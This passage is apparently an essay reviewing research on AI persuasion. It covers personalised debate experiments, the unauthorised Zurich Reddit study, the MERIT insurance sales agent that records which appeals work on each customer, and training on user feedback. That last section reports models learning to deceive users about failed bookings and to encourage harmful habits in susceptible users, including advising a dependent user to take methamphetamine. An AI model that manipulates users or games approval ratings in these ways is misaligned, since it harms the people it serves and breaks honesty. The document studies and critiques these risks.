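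Noggle thinks Irving's manipulation is plausibly not wrong on balance, though it would still have been better to help Tonya without it. An assistant can nearly always help without manipulating. It can tell Tonya what she wrote in March, ask whether anything has changed, and then help with the message if she still wants to send it. An open reminder also lets her correct errors in the assistant's memory at once, which she couldn't do if the reminder were hidden. Chatbots sometimes assume that a question asked on behalf of a relative is about the user, and Tonya might have been describing her sister's marriage.

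*When History Overrides Intent* found that people are less likely to finish a task when the assistant resists openly. But if the assistant resisted quietly, Tonya would send her partner a message whose tone she hadn't chosen.

### What developers' written rules leave open

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this wording. The passage also covers mass surveillance and threats to civic participation, so it seems to be mainly about large-scale abuse. It gives no test for whether a remembered worry has had too much influence on the career advice a user receives.

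Other commitments deal more directly with whose aim a reply serves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) says the company wants its models to help users make their own decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI also promises, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. A model that followed these rules would not offer the gambler a wager for the bookmaker's sake. It could still silently favour high-paying jobs for the man with money worries, because no agenda or revenue is involved. These commitments are also statements of intent, not evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

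In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec. The section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It has the spec's highest level of authority, so neither operators nor users can override it. It is especially relevant to memory because reliance can build up over many conversations.

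The Model Spec also commits OpenAI to protecting users' privacy and, in products such as ChatGPT, to being open about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour. Privacy rules can keep outsiders from learning about Joan's fear of redundancy without determining how ChatGPT may use it when talking to her. Even if she read every published rule, she might not know that a remark she made in March had changed the advice she got in June.

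Anthropic's opt-in rule for health, religion and politics applies earlier, when information is stored, and keeps some easily exploited facts out of Claude's later conversations. It doesn't exclude divorces or fears about work. And if Claude treated a gambling problem as health information, it might not store the limit that the man in the example would want it to remember.

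## Debate experiments that gave the AI facts about its opponent

Rules on what an assistant may remember matter more if remembered facts make it more persuasive. Several teams have tested this by giving a language model a few facts about a person and measuring whether the facts helped it change that person's mind. The best-known test is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a debate experiment with 900 people in the United States.

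Each participant first answered a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The software then paired them with another participant or with GPT-4. It gave them a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue, whatever they believed. The debate took about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the 600 debates, the opponent could see the person's survey answers. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, so the researchers could measure whether they had moved towards their opponent's side.

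The debates took place between December 2023 and April 2024, with a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reproduces the instructions given to GPT-4. They listed the six traits, marked political orientation as important, and told GPT-4 to use the information "astutely" to make its arguments more persuasive. They also told it never to mention the traits or that it knew them. Participants therefore had little chance of noticing how their survey answers had shaped the arguments. But unlike someone talking to an assistant with a hidden aim, they knew their opponent was arguing for a side.

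### What the 81% figure means

Salvi and colleagues' main result compares people who debated GPT-4 when it had their survey answers with people who debated a human who did not have those answers. The odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher in the GPT-4 group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 26.0% to 160.7%, so the effect could be much smaller or larger.

An 81.2% rise in the odds of agreement means a smaller percentage rise in its probability. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If 30 of every 100 people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and an 81.2% rise takes them to 0.78. Dividing 0.78 by 1.78 gives a probability of 0.44, so about 44 people in 100 would agree with GPT-4, 14 more than with a human. An 81.2% rise in the probability would have meant 54 people. If 60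 in 100 had agreed with a human, the same rise in odds would bring the number to 73.

The paper's other widely quoted figure, 64.4%, is the same result in a different form, since 1.812 divided by 2.812 is 0.644. When GPT-4 with the survey answers and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The figure is not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed.

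According to the preprint, people who debated another human moved on average 0.22 of a point away from their opponent on the five-point scale, while people who debated a GPT-4 that had their survey answers moved 0.14 towards it. More than half of the 0.36-point difference therefore comes from people hardening their views when they debated a human. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the format partly caused this, because participants wrote out their own case before reading the other side's.

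*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) at one point misreports the 81% figure as an 81.2% increase in the "probability of persuasion with personalization". This confuses odds with probability and attributes the whole gap between a machine and a human to personalisation.

### GPT-4 with and without the facts

The headline comparison changes two things at once, because the opponent is a machine and also has the survey answers. To find out what the answers contributed, one has to compare GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them. The 2025 paper reported that this difference was statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. (A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the facts had made none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

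That claim was wrong, and in September 2026 the team published an *Author Correction* (2026) for a calculation error. After the correction, the odds of agreement were 48.7% higher when GPT-4 had the survey answers than when it did not, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. By the conversion used above, GPT-4 with the answers would come out ahead in about 60% of untied comparisons with GPT-4 without them, but the true figure could plausibly be from 49% to 69%. Salvi and colleagues now say they cannot conclusively establish that personalisation gave GPT-4 an additional advantage. They attribute this to the small groups, which had 150 debates each.

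The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence that knowing six traits makes an AI more persuasive, though the best estimate is still a fairly large gain. People who received their opponent's survey answers did no better than people who didn't, but they had only a few minutes to use them. GPT-4's writing style did not differ noticeably with and without the traits. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the traits may have influenced which issues it raised.

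### Larger studies with smaller gains

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already made the direct comparison with many more people. In July 2023, they had GPT-4 write a message of about 200 words for each of several thousand Americans, arguing for a position on digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Some people got a message tailored to between one and nine of their own traits, including age, gender, religion, occupation and party. Others got a generic message, or one tailored to traits they did not have. The study had 8,587 participants, including a control group that read nothing.

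Messages tailored to the reader's actual traits raised support by 4.83 percentage points on average, and general messages raised it by 6.20, but the difference was not statistically significant. On sanctions against China, however, the tailored messages did clearly worse, raising support by 7.29 points compared with 11.94 for the general messages. Each additional trait the AI knew about the reader added an estimated 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

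The messages written for the wrong traits gained only 3.12 points, significantly less than the general messages. An assistant that relies on an inaccurate memory profile may therefore be less persuasive than one that has no information about the user.

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested conversations instead of single messages. It included three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants chatted for nine minutes on average with a model that tried to persuade them on a political issue. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

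Hackenburg and colleagues personalised these conversations in three ways. The simplest was to tell the model how strongly the person agreed with the statement and the reasons they had given in their own words. The other two used this information and nine demographic and political facts, one to train the model and the other to train a second model that picked the most promising reply. Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, a small increase of about 5%. No single method added more than one point.

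### Why the results differ

The studies gave their models different kinds of facts. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported a significant gain from messages that ChatGPT fitted to people's psychological profiles, in seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. Teeny and Matz later argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had found no such gain because they used simple demographics instead of richer psychological characteristics. This is plausible for a case like Joan's, where her fear of redundancy is a much better clue than her age to why she might buy a course in data analysis.

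In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that GPT-4 may not have tailored its messages enough. But they find the argument about demographics puzzling, because party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are what campaigns know about voters. They add that their study measured attitude change directly in a large randomised experiment, unlike several of the studies cited against them. Psychological facts haven't always produced large gains either. According to the preprint by Salvi and colleagues, political ads fitted to readers' personalities had a slight advantage in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024).

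The study of 77,000 people is also hard to explain this way. A person's own account of why they hold a view should be more useful to a persuader than their age, but it made the models only slightly more persuasive. The accounts did not, however, describe people's fears or weaknesses.

Another possible explanation is that tailoring needs a conversation, in which the model can follow up on the facts it has about a person. Hackenburg and Margetts thought the gain might be larger in dialogue than in a single message. In the study of 77,000 people, chatting with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written, and chatting with GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more. But personalisation added little to those conversations. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly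 more persuasive than a generic one.

Dialogue may hide the value of prior knowledge. People who argue with a chatbot tell it what they think and why, so a model that starts with no facts about them soon has some. Comparing a personalised conversation with an ordinary one therefore measures the value of knowing those things a few minutes earlier, not the value of facts the person would never mention in that conversation, which memory can supply.

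Tailoring also adds less when the general argument is already strong. The most effective instruction Hackenburg and colleagues tried told models to give people plenty of facts and evidence. Models given it shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. If the best case for a policy appeals to almost everyone, tailoring it to a retired Republican may weaken it. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes.

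Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared its personalised AI with. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments on political persuasion in which Lin and colleagues gave every participant personalised answers. A later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but when the team added a group without personalised answers in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference. In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, GPT-4's personalised texts did no better than a neutral text, but no group read GPT-4's arguments without personalisation, so the result can't show whether tailoring helped or hurt.

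Yazan and colleagues' own experiment included an untailored assistant and used a newer model, GPT-5.4. The 407 participants read about an invented city planning a flood barrier, and about experts who wanted to set money aside for its risks. An assistant then argued against the experts. For some participants it was warm, with praise and emojis. For some it used contextualisation, which means framing a message in terms familiar to the recipient. It announced that it would base its explanations on the person's job, studies or hobbies, then used analogies from that field.

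The plain assistant, with neither feature, was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or contextualisation made it less persuasive, while adding both restored its persuasiveness but did not raise it above the plain version's. In every group, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. So the assistant could turn people against expert advice without using personal facts about them.

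This is weaker evidence against other kinds of tailoring. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone and changed only how it presented them. It also drew attention to the personal information it had, whereas GPT-4 had instructions to conceal such information in the debates. A remark about someone's background may make them more guarded than a carefully chosen argument would. The participants also had no stake in a fictional city, so the assistant could not have appealed to their real hopes or fears, even with information about them.

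### An unauthorised test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried personalised persuasion on people who had not agreed to be in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue with it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. In late 2024 and early 2025, the team's accounts posted more than a thousand comments written by language models. For some comments, another model first read the poster's earlier posts and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Inferring facts from things people wrote for other reasons is closer to how an assistant's memory works than collecting those facts in a survey.

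The team did not tell the posters or the moderators about the experiment, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Some of the accounts had used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The team was not justified in deceiving people who had come for an honest argument, sometimes about painful subjects, even though asking for consent might have made them more suspicious of the comments.

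In a draft of the results, personalised comments succeeded about 18% of the time, compared with 17% for comments that were not personalised and roughly 3% for human commenters. These figures fit the pattern in the larger studies, but they are weak evidence because the work never went through peer review. The false life stories may also have made the AI comments more convincing, which would complicate the comparison with humans in particular. People who post on this forum have also already asked others to change their minds.

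### From one session to months of memory

Of the four conditions, these experiments gave the AI some knowledge and an aim the researchers chose. In the survey experiments, the researchers also created the opportunity by assigning a topic and a time, so the AI could not wait until a person was tired or lonely, or start with a belief that would be easier to change.

The models also had limited feedback. They could respond to what a person had just written, but they kept no record of which appeals had worked on that person before. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to adding this kind of learning when they trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the person's mind most. Using it with open models added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3, far more than the average gain from personalisation. But the basic version had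 learned what works on people in general, whereas a sales agent with memory would have information about how one particular customer had responded.

In the larger experiments on political questions, which used models from 2023 to 2025, knowing someone's age, job and politics added little to the AI's persuasiveness. Most of the effect came from arguments that would work on almost anyone, so turning off memory would not make an assistant unpersuasive.

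But these experiments provide much less evidence about the kinds of entries that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's memory, such as a user's loneliness or fear of failure in career decisions. None of them told a model about a person's private fear and then asked it to influence a decision where that fear was relevant. An average can also hide large differences between people. Hackenburg and Margetts found that participants aged 46 or older responded significantly more to personalised messages than younger ones did, although this was one of several group comparisons.

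It is also unclear whether a gain of half a point would build up if an assistant returned to the same belief every week, or fade between conversations. In the study of 77,000 people, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later, but that figure is for persuasion in general, not the part due to personalisation. To measure what memory adds, researchers would have to give two copies of an assistant the same aim, let only one keep its history with each user, and follow both groups for months.

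## A sales agent that remembers which appeals worked

*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a sales agent that keeps its history with each customer. Each year it tries to persuade the same person to renew their car insurance. Before replying, it consults notes on how that person haggled in earlier years, how much they trusted it and which kinds of appeal seemed to work. The researchers argue that earlier memory systems stored facts about people, and that recalling what a customer said is a different skill from knowing how to persuade them.

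MERIT gives a full design for an agent that adapts how it tries to influence customers. But a language model played the customers, so the work doesn't show whether the agent would persuade real people.

### Sixty invented customers

To give the agent a history to learn from, the team created a dataset called PERSIST. They combined seven types of customer, such as sceptical or budget-conscious, with five personality traits and three income brackets. That gave 105 possible customers, from which three experts chose 60. The dataset contains 643 conversations about insurance renewals between 2015 and 2025, about 11 per customer. The conversations average 31 messages.

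Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote most of the customers' messages. People wrote some of them and checked every conversation for consistency with earlier years. Before some conversations, the software gave the customer a random life event that changed how they bargained. Losing a job made a customer more sensitive to price. An accident made them more interested in comprehensive cover and add-ons, and a bad experience with a claim reduced their trust.

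### How the dataset's salesman chose an appeal

The salesman in these conversations was a separate program from MERIT. It could give plain information, stress the insurer's reliability, appeal to feelings, use facts and reasoning, cite other people's recommendations, or fit its pitch to the customer's priorities. A rule picked the next approach at random, with probabilities that depended on two numbers.

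One number is a habit weight, which records how strongly the salesman tends to follow one approach with another when talking to this customer. The other measures fit. Gemini sets it at every turn from the customer's mood, profile and apparent intention, and a value of 1 is neutral. The software multiplies weight by fit for each of the six approaches, and an approach's probability is its share of the total:

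probability = (weight × fit) ÷ (sum of weight × fit over all six approaches)

Suppose the salesman has just presented some facts, and the six weights are equal. The customer sounds anxious, so Gemini doubles the fit of an emotional appeal and leaves the other five at 1. The probability of an emotional appeal is now 2/7, or about 29%.

The habit weights change more slowly. Gemini grades each exchange, and the software averages the last five grades on a scale from 0 to 1. An average above 0.8 adds 0.005 to the weight of the step the salesman has just taken, in this case from facts to feelings. An average between 0.6 and 0.8 adds half as much, and a lower average reduces the weight. If every weight starts at 1/6, using this step forty times with averages above 0.8 raises its weight by 0.2, to 0.367. The next time the customer sounds anxious after hearing facts, the probability of an emotional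 appeal is about 47%.

| | Weight of the emotional appeal | Probability with neutral fit | Probability with doubled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.167 | 17% | 29% |
| After 40 well-graded uses | 0.367 | 31% | 47% |

The starting weights in this example are invented, and the result depends on them. If each weight started at 1, the same forty uses would raise the probability only from 29% to 32%. Forty uses of one step would also make up about a quarter of all the replies a customer receives in ten years. Because the average covers five turns, the rule can also credit an emotional appeal for a good run that began with the facts.

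### What MERIT keeps about each customer

MERIT does not use this rule. A language model writes its replies, and the software guides that model with four kinds of record for each customer and year:

1. *Session memory* summarises the conversation and notes whether the agent succeeded. It also contains the customer's income bracket, main personality trait and customer type.
2. *Strategy-outcome memory* keeps a running score for each kind of appeal. The score rises most when the customer has recently seemed close to a decision.
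3. *Latent persuasion state* estimates how persuadable the customer is. It covers trust, price sensitivity, readiness to decide, and how far logical, emotional and credibility-based appeals have each moved them. Trust and price sensitivity are running averages, so a single angry message changes them only gradually.
4. *Concession memory* logs the opening price, the discounts the customer asked for, the agent's offers and the result, with a summary of which concessions worked.

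ChatGPT's saved memories, by comparison, include many personal facts but no known tally of successful appeals.

MERIT also has a library of reasons why particular replies should work on a particular customer. To build it, the team took the earliest 80% of each customer's conversations and had the language model write three possible replies at every turn. GPT-5 scored how persuasive each reply was and explained what made the best one effective. The software then stored that reply with its explanation. If Joan were a customer, an entry might record that she responds to a fixed monthly price because she worries about sudden bills.

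When a customer sends a message, the software adds records to the model's prompt. It always includes summaries of the customer's persuasion state, strategy scores and past concessions. It also adds the two past conversations most similar to the current exchange, judging similarity 80% by meaning and 20% by shared words, along with related conversations from the same or the following year. Finally, it adds the eight most relevant explanations from the library.

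Nobody retrains the model, so an operator could add such a system to a model it rents from another company and keep the records when it switches to a newer one. One advantage for customers is that everything the agent has learned about them is stored in files, so deleting the files would remove it.

The agent's records are weak evidence of which appeals persuade customers. The library consists of candidate replies that no customer ever answered, and GPT-5 only predicts whether a reply is persuasive. The strategy scores depend on how the customer behaved, but any appeal scores well if it comes when the customer is already close to renewing. Someone who had decided to renew before the conversation began would make every appeal look effective. To find out which appeals changed a customer's mind, the agent would have to vary them deliberately and compare the results.

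### What the scores measure

Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored MERIT's replies from 1 to 5 for how well they advanced the sale. MERIT averaged 4.10 when it ran on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, and 4.74 when it ran on the more capable GLM-5.1. Kirti and colleagues compared it with eleven alternatives, and it beat all of them on both models. Three of the alternatives show where the gains came from:

| System | Score with Qwen 2.5 3B | Score with GLM-5.1 |
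|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 3.25 | 3.52 |
| Search of past conversations | 3.79 | 3.82 |
| RecurSum, a running summary | 2.93 | 4.68 |
| MERIT | 4.10 | 4.74 |

RecurSum condenses past conversations into a summary and keeps no tally of appeals. On the stronger model, it came within 0.06 points of MERIT's score. A capable model with an ordinary summary of a customer's past may therefore get most of the benefit of MERIT's specialised records, at least by this judge's scores. Commercial assistants already keep similar summaries.

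Another result is harder to interpret. When the team removed any one of MERIT's five parts, its score on the small model fell to between 2.24 and 2.57, below the 3.25 that the same model scored with no added memory. The team concludes that the parts depend on one another, but the incomplete prompt may instead have confused a small model.

Three human annotators also compared MERIT with RecurSum on the small model and judged that MERIT made more progress towards the sale in 51 of 75 dialogues and less in 15. But they were reading sales conversations and had no insurance of their own to renew. The researchers report that between 70.4% and 83.3% of customers accepted each year but give no rate for an agent without memory, so the experiment doesn't show that memory increased sales, even to simulated customers.

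Another problem is that Gemini simulated the customers, graded the salesman in the dataset and scored MERIT's replies. Any bias it has towards a certain style of sales talk could therefore affect the result at every stage.

Simulated customers can also exaggerate the value of personal information. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on clients that a language model played from written profiles. When the persuaders could read the client's profile and plan around it, their effect in debates, as rated by another model, rose by 18.24% on average. In the study of 77,000 British adults, personalisation increased the effect on real people by only about 5%. The two figures measure different things, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a simulated client's profile is the script for its behaviour, and no such script exists for a real person. MERIT has the same advantage,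 because its records include the trait and income bracket that define each customer.

Some of the gain in Han and colleagues' test may not have come from knowing the client, since even a mismatched profile raised the score. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 4.81 out of 9 in debates without a profile, 5.17 with a profile that didn't match the client, and 5.87 with the right one. The team also ran a small check of the simulated clients against real people. Five people held 50 conversations with a persuader, and simulated clients based on them held matching conversations. The two sets of scores correlated only moderately, at 0.45 to 0.50.

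In principle, MERIT meets all four conditions for manipulation. It has information about the customer, the aim of making a sale, an opportunity at each renewal and feedback from earlier years. The aim isn't hidden, since customers expect an insurer's agent to sell insurance. But a real customer wouldn't see the estimate of how persuadable they are, or the note explaining which appeal suits them.

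Whether such an agent manipulated customers would depend on how it used those notes. In years when a customer had a major or adverse life event, scores for emotional appeal rose by 0.034 and scores for logical argument fell by 0.027. These changes are tiny, and some of the emotion may have been ordinary sympathy after an accident. But a seller who uses less argument and more emotional appeal with someone who has just lost a job is doing what Rudinow warns about in writing on manipulation.

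### How beliefs move during a conversation

MERIT has to estimate how close a customer is to a decision after each message. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people directly, using their system PersuasionTrace. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before a conversation with GPT-5, after each of its messages and at the end. The team analysed 255 conversations, though some analyses used fewer.

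Some participants discussed a general topic, such as whether social media makes people stupid. Others brought a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 argued against whichever side the person leaned towards. It shifted people's views significantly more than an unrelated conversation did, on both general topics and personal decisions. The result on personal decisions matters for assistants with memory, because people consult them about their own lives more than about general topics.

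The researchers then grouped 84 people by how their ratings changed from turn to turn. The ratings of 44 people barely changed, while those of the other 40 changed a lot early on and then moved partly back. A seller who could follow these changes would have a reason to give up quickly on the first group and to ask the second to sign before their ratings moved back. The split is provisional, since it mostly reflects how much people's ratings changed overall, and Moore and colleagues say they need more data to separate finer patterns.

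MERIT's strategy scores would be useful with real customers only if a person who responds to an emotional appeal one year is likely to respond to one the next. This study can't show whether people are that consistent, because each participant took part once. Its evidence about kinds of appeal is also limited. Among 32 participants, messages that relied more on authority had slightly less effect, and the same pattern appeared in 750 debates from Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Neither dataset showed a clear effect of logical or emotional appeals.

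The team also tested whether language models make realistic stand-ins for people. They compared GPT-5 with a crude persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false. Ordinary simulated people changed their beliefs more in response to the crude persuader. In one conversation about internet censorship, bare repetition moved the simulated person's belief by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than 0.01.

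When the researchers ranked six persuaders, the crude one came first or second against ordinary simulated people, but last against a simulator that kept an explicit set of linked beliefs and updated them by fixed rules. The choice of simulator can therefore determine which sales technique looks best. PERSIST's customers had detailed profiles and histories, which may have made them less gullible. Human reviewers checked that these customers were consistent and plausible, but didn't test whether real customers would react to a pitch the same way.

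### A chatbot that gives way to the user

A persuader that knows more about a person may also become easier for that person to sway. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed text, a standard chatbot and a personalised one, with just over 80 people in each group. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had to argue against each person's position on questions such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers. The personalised chatbot had the person's background, a one-sentence self-description, some general opinions and their written view on the topic.

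People's opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points on a five-point scale after the text, 0.87 after the standard chatbot and 0.93 after the personalised one. Neither chatbot differed significantly from the text. The averages count movement in either direction, so they include people who became more opposed to the chatbot's view.

The chatbots' positions changed more, by 1.19 points for the standard version and 1.48 for the personalised one. They mostly moved towards the user's position, despite instructions to hold the opposite view. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much. A company that wanted to use memory for sales would therefore have to give its agent information about the customer and also stop it from moving towards the customer's position.

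There are hints that personal details can help a persuader with some people. In six of the personalised conversations and one of the standard ones, the person moved so far that the two sides swapped positions. Among the 73 participants who reported changing their opinion, the messages most often rated "persuasive" were those in which the chatbot used the person's own stories. But one participant rated such a message persuasive and then restated their original view. This is a reason to be cautious about MERIT's scores, which measure how persuasive a reply looks.

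### Predicting what will persuade someone from old posts

MERIT learns from earlier sales conversations with the same customer, but most of what people tell an assistant has nothing to do with a sale. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) examined whether more general writing can help predict what will change a person's mind. They used r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum from the Zurich experiment. The people studied had written an average of 784 earlier posts and comments each, on that forum and elsewhere.

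Their system uses two language models that the team trained. The first reads a new post and writes a question for searching the author's history. For a post about healthcare, the question might be whether the author values individual autonomy above collective benefit. The second turns the search results into a short profile. A third model, which the team did not train, reads the profile and predicts whether a given reply will change the author's mind.

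When Llama-3.3-70B made the predictions, the F1 score rose from 0.33 without history to 0.47 with the trained profiles. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed successes and false alarms. Profiles limited to demographic traits reached only 0.38, which fits Teeny and Matz's argument that demographics are a poor guide to what persuades a person.

The improvement looks smaller on another measure. The chance that the model ranked a successful reply above an unsuccessful one rose only from 65% to 68%, and it fell slightly when GPT-4o mini made the predictions. History seems to contain some information about what will persuade a person, but these models extracted only a little of it.

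The most useful old posts were less likely than the least useful ones to share the new post's topic. If this holds for assistants, a remark Joan made about her family could help sell her a course, even under a rule that kept career conversations out of career advertising. However, the models disagreed about which old posts were useful. Two models' top five posts typically had only one or two in common. If those posts had revealed something lasting about a person, the models should have agreed more often.

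Park and colleagues only predicted outcomes and did not try to persuade anyone. But a company could use such a predictor to send whichever of several draft replies is most likely to persuade a particular user. Hackenburg and colleagues' reply-picking model worked similarly.

### Reading the body for the right moment

An assistant could also use what it knows to time its appeals. Old chats might reveal Joan's weak moments, but a watch or headset could measure signs of her state directly. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that received such signals without telling the user. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held.

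In two of the four conversations, the software sent figures to the model showing how much these signals had varied during the person's last turn. It also instructed the model to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. Participants learned only after the second conversation that the chatbot could read their signals.

Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot more persuasive when it had the signals, at 3.75 against 2.33 on a seven-point scale. Across all four conversations, they also shifted towards the chatbot's view more often when it had the signals, in 25 of 47 cases compared with 12 of 46 without them.

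That is a large difference for a small study, and the signals may not have caused it. The chatbot received either both the signals and the instructions to adapt, or neither. No participant talked to a chatbot that had the instructions but meaningless numbers in place of the signals, so the experiment can't show whether the model interpreted the signals correctly. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals (about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise), so it may have persuaded people partly by sounding more certain.

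The chatbot could change its tone to suit the moment, but the researchers decided when each conversation took place. The study therefore doesn't test whether a persuader gains by choosing when to raise a subject.

Telling participants about the sensing seems to have changed what they thought of the chatbot more than how much it influenced them. After the disclosure, the advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. Wei and colleagues found no clear change in how far the signals moved people's opinions, though with 24 participants they could easily have missed one. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". A general notice that an assistant uses memory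 could also leave users unable to tell which replies the memory had shaped.

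## Training on user approval and the targeting of susceptible users

MERIT's designers built it to sell insurance. A model can also acquire a manipulative aim that nobody chose, if its developers treat user approval as a sign of quality and reward it in training, and some users approve of replies that harm them.

### How ratings can create an aim

Once a model can write fluently, developers refine it with reinforcement learning, a method that makes behaviour more common when it earns a high score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the procedure. When the score comes from users, it works like this:

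1. The model replies to a large number of prompts.
2. Users rate some of the replies, for example with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers can also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would rate other replies.
3. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model writes new replies, and the cycle repeats.

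A thumbs up counts the same whether the user liked good advice or flattery. Suppose 1,000 people tell an assistant about a habit they are trying to give up, and 20 of them (2%) are susceptible, meaning that they tend to approve of replies that encourage the habit. Among the other 980, 70% approve of sound advice and 20% approve of encouragement. Among the 20, 30% approve of sound advice and 90% approve of encouragement. These rates are invented, but they show how the totals work:

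| What the assistant does | Approvals from 980 ordinary users | Approvals from 20 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 686 | 6 | 692 |
| Encourages everyone | 196 | 18 | 214 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 686 | 18 | 704 |

The model gets the most approval by treating these 20 people differently. This triples the approval rate in their conversations but raises the total by less than 2%. Even though the total gain is small, training can change how the model answers these 20 people without changing how it answers anyone else, because its replies depend on its context.

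The assistant also has to recognise susceptible users. If it identified all 20 but mistook 49 ordinary users (5%) for susceptible ones, it would gain 12 approvals and lose about 25. When susceptible users are rare, targeting them increases total approvals only if the assistant has an accurate cue, and a memory profile could contain one.

### What models learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce such a strategy. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both groups, and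 repeated the process.

The study used four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as gambling, smoking or theft. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed and the users could not see the error. In the third, they wanted advice on whether to try something risky. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own views.

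At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harmful replies. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging the habits its users described. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The advice chatbot left out risks, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme opinions. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

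The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when susceptible users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

In a version with 10% susceptible users, the researchers compared the model's replies to two copies of the same man, which differed only in their character traits. The man was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and could barely stay awake at work. One copy depended heavily on the chatbot, and the model told him to take the drug. It suggested exercise or meditation to the other. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The reasoning often also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for that supposed benefit, though such reasoning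 may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The researchers decided in advance what susceptible users would like. For conversations about overspending, they told the rating model that a susceptible user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and that an ordinary user wanted the chatbot to advise against it. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit such a difference between users, but not how many real people would rate replies this way.

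### The cue that gave susceptible users away

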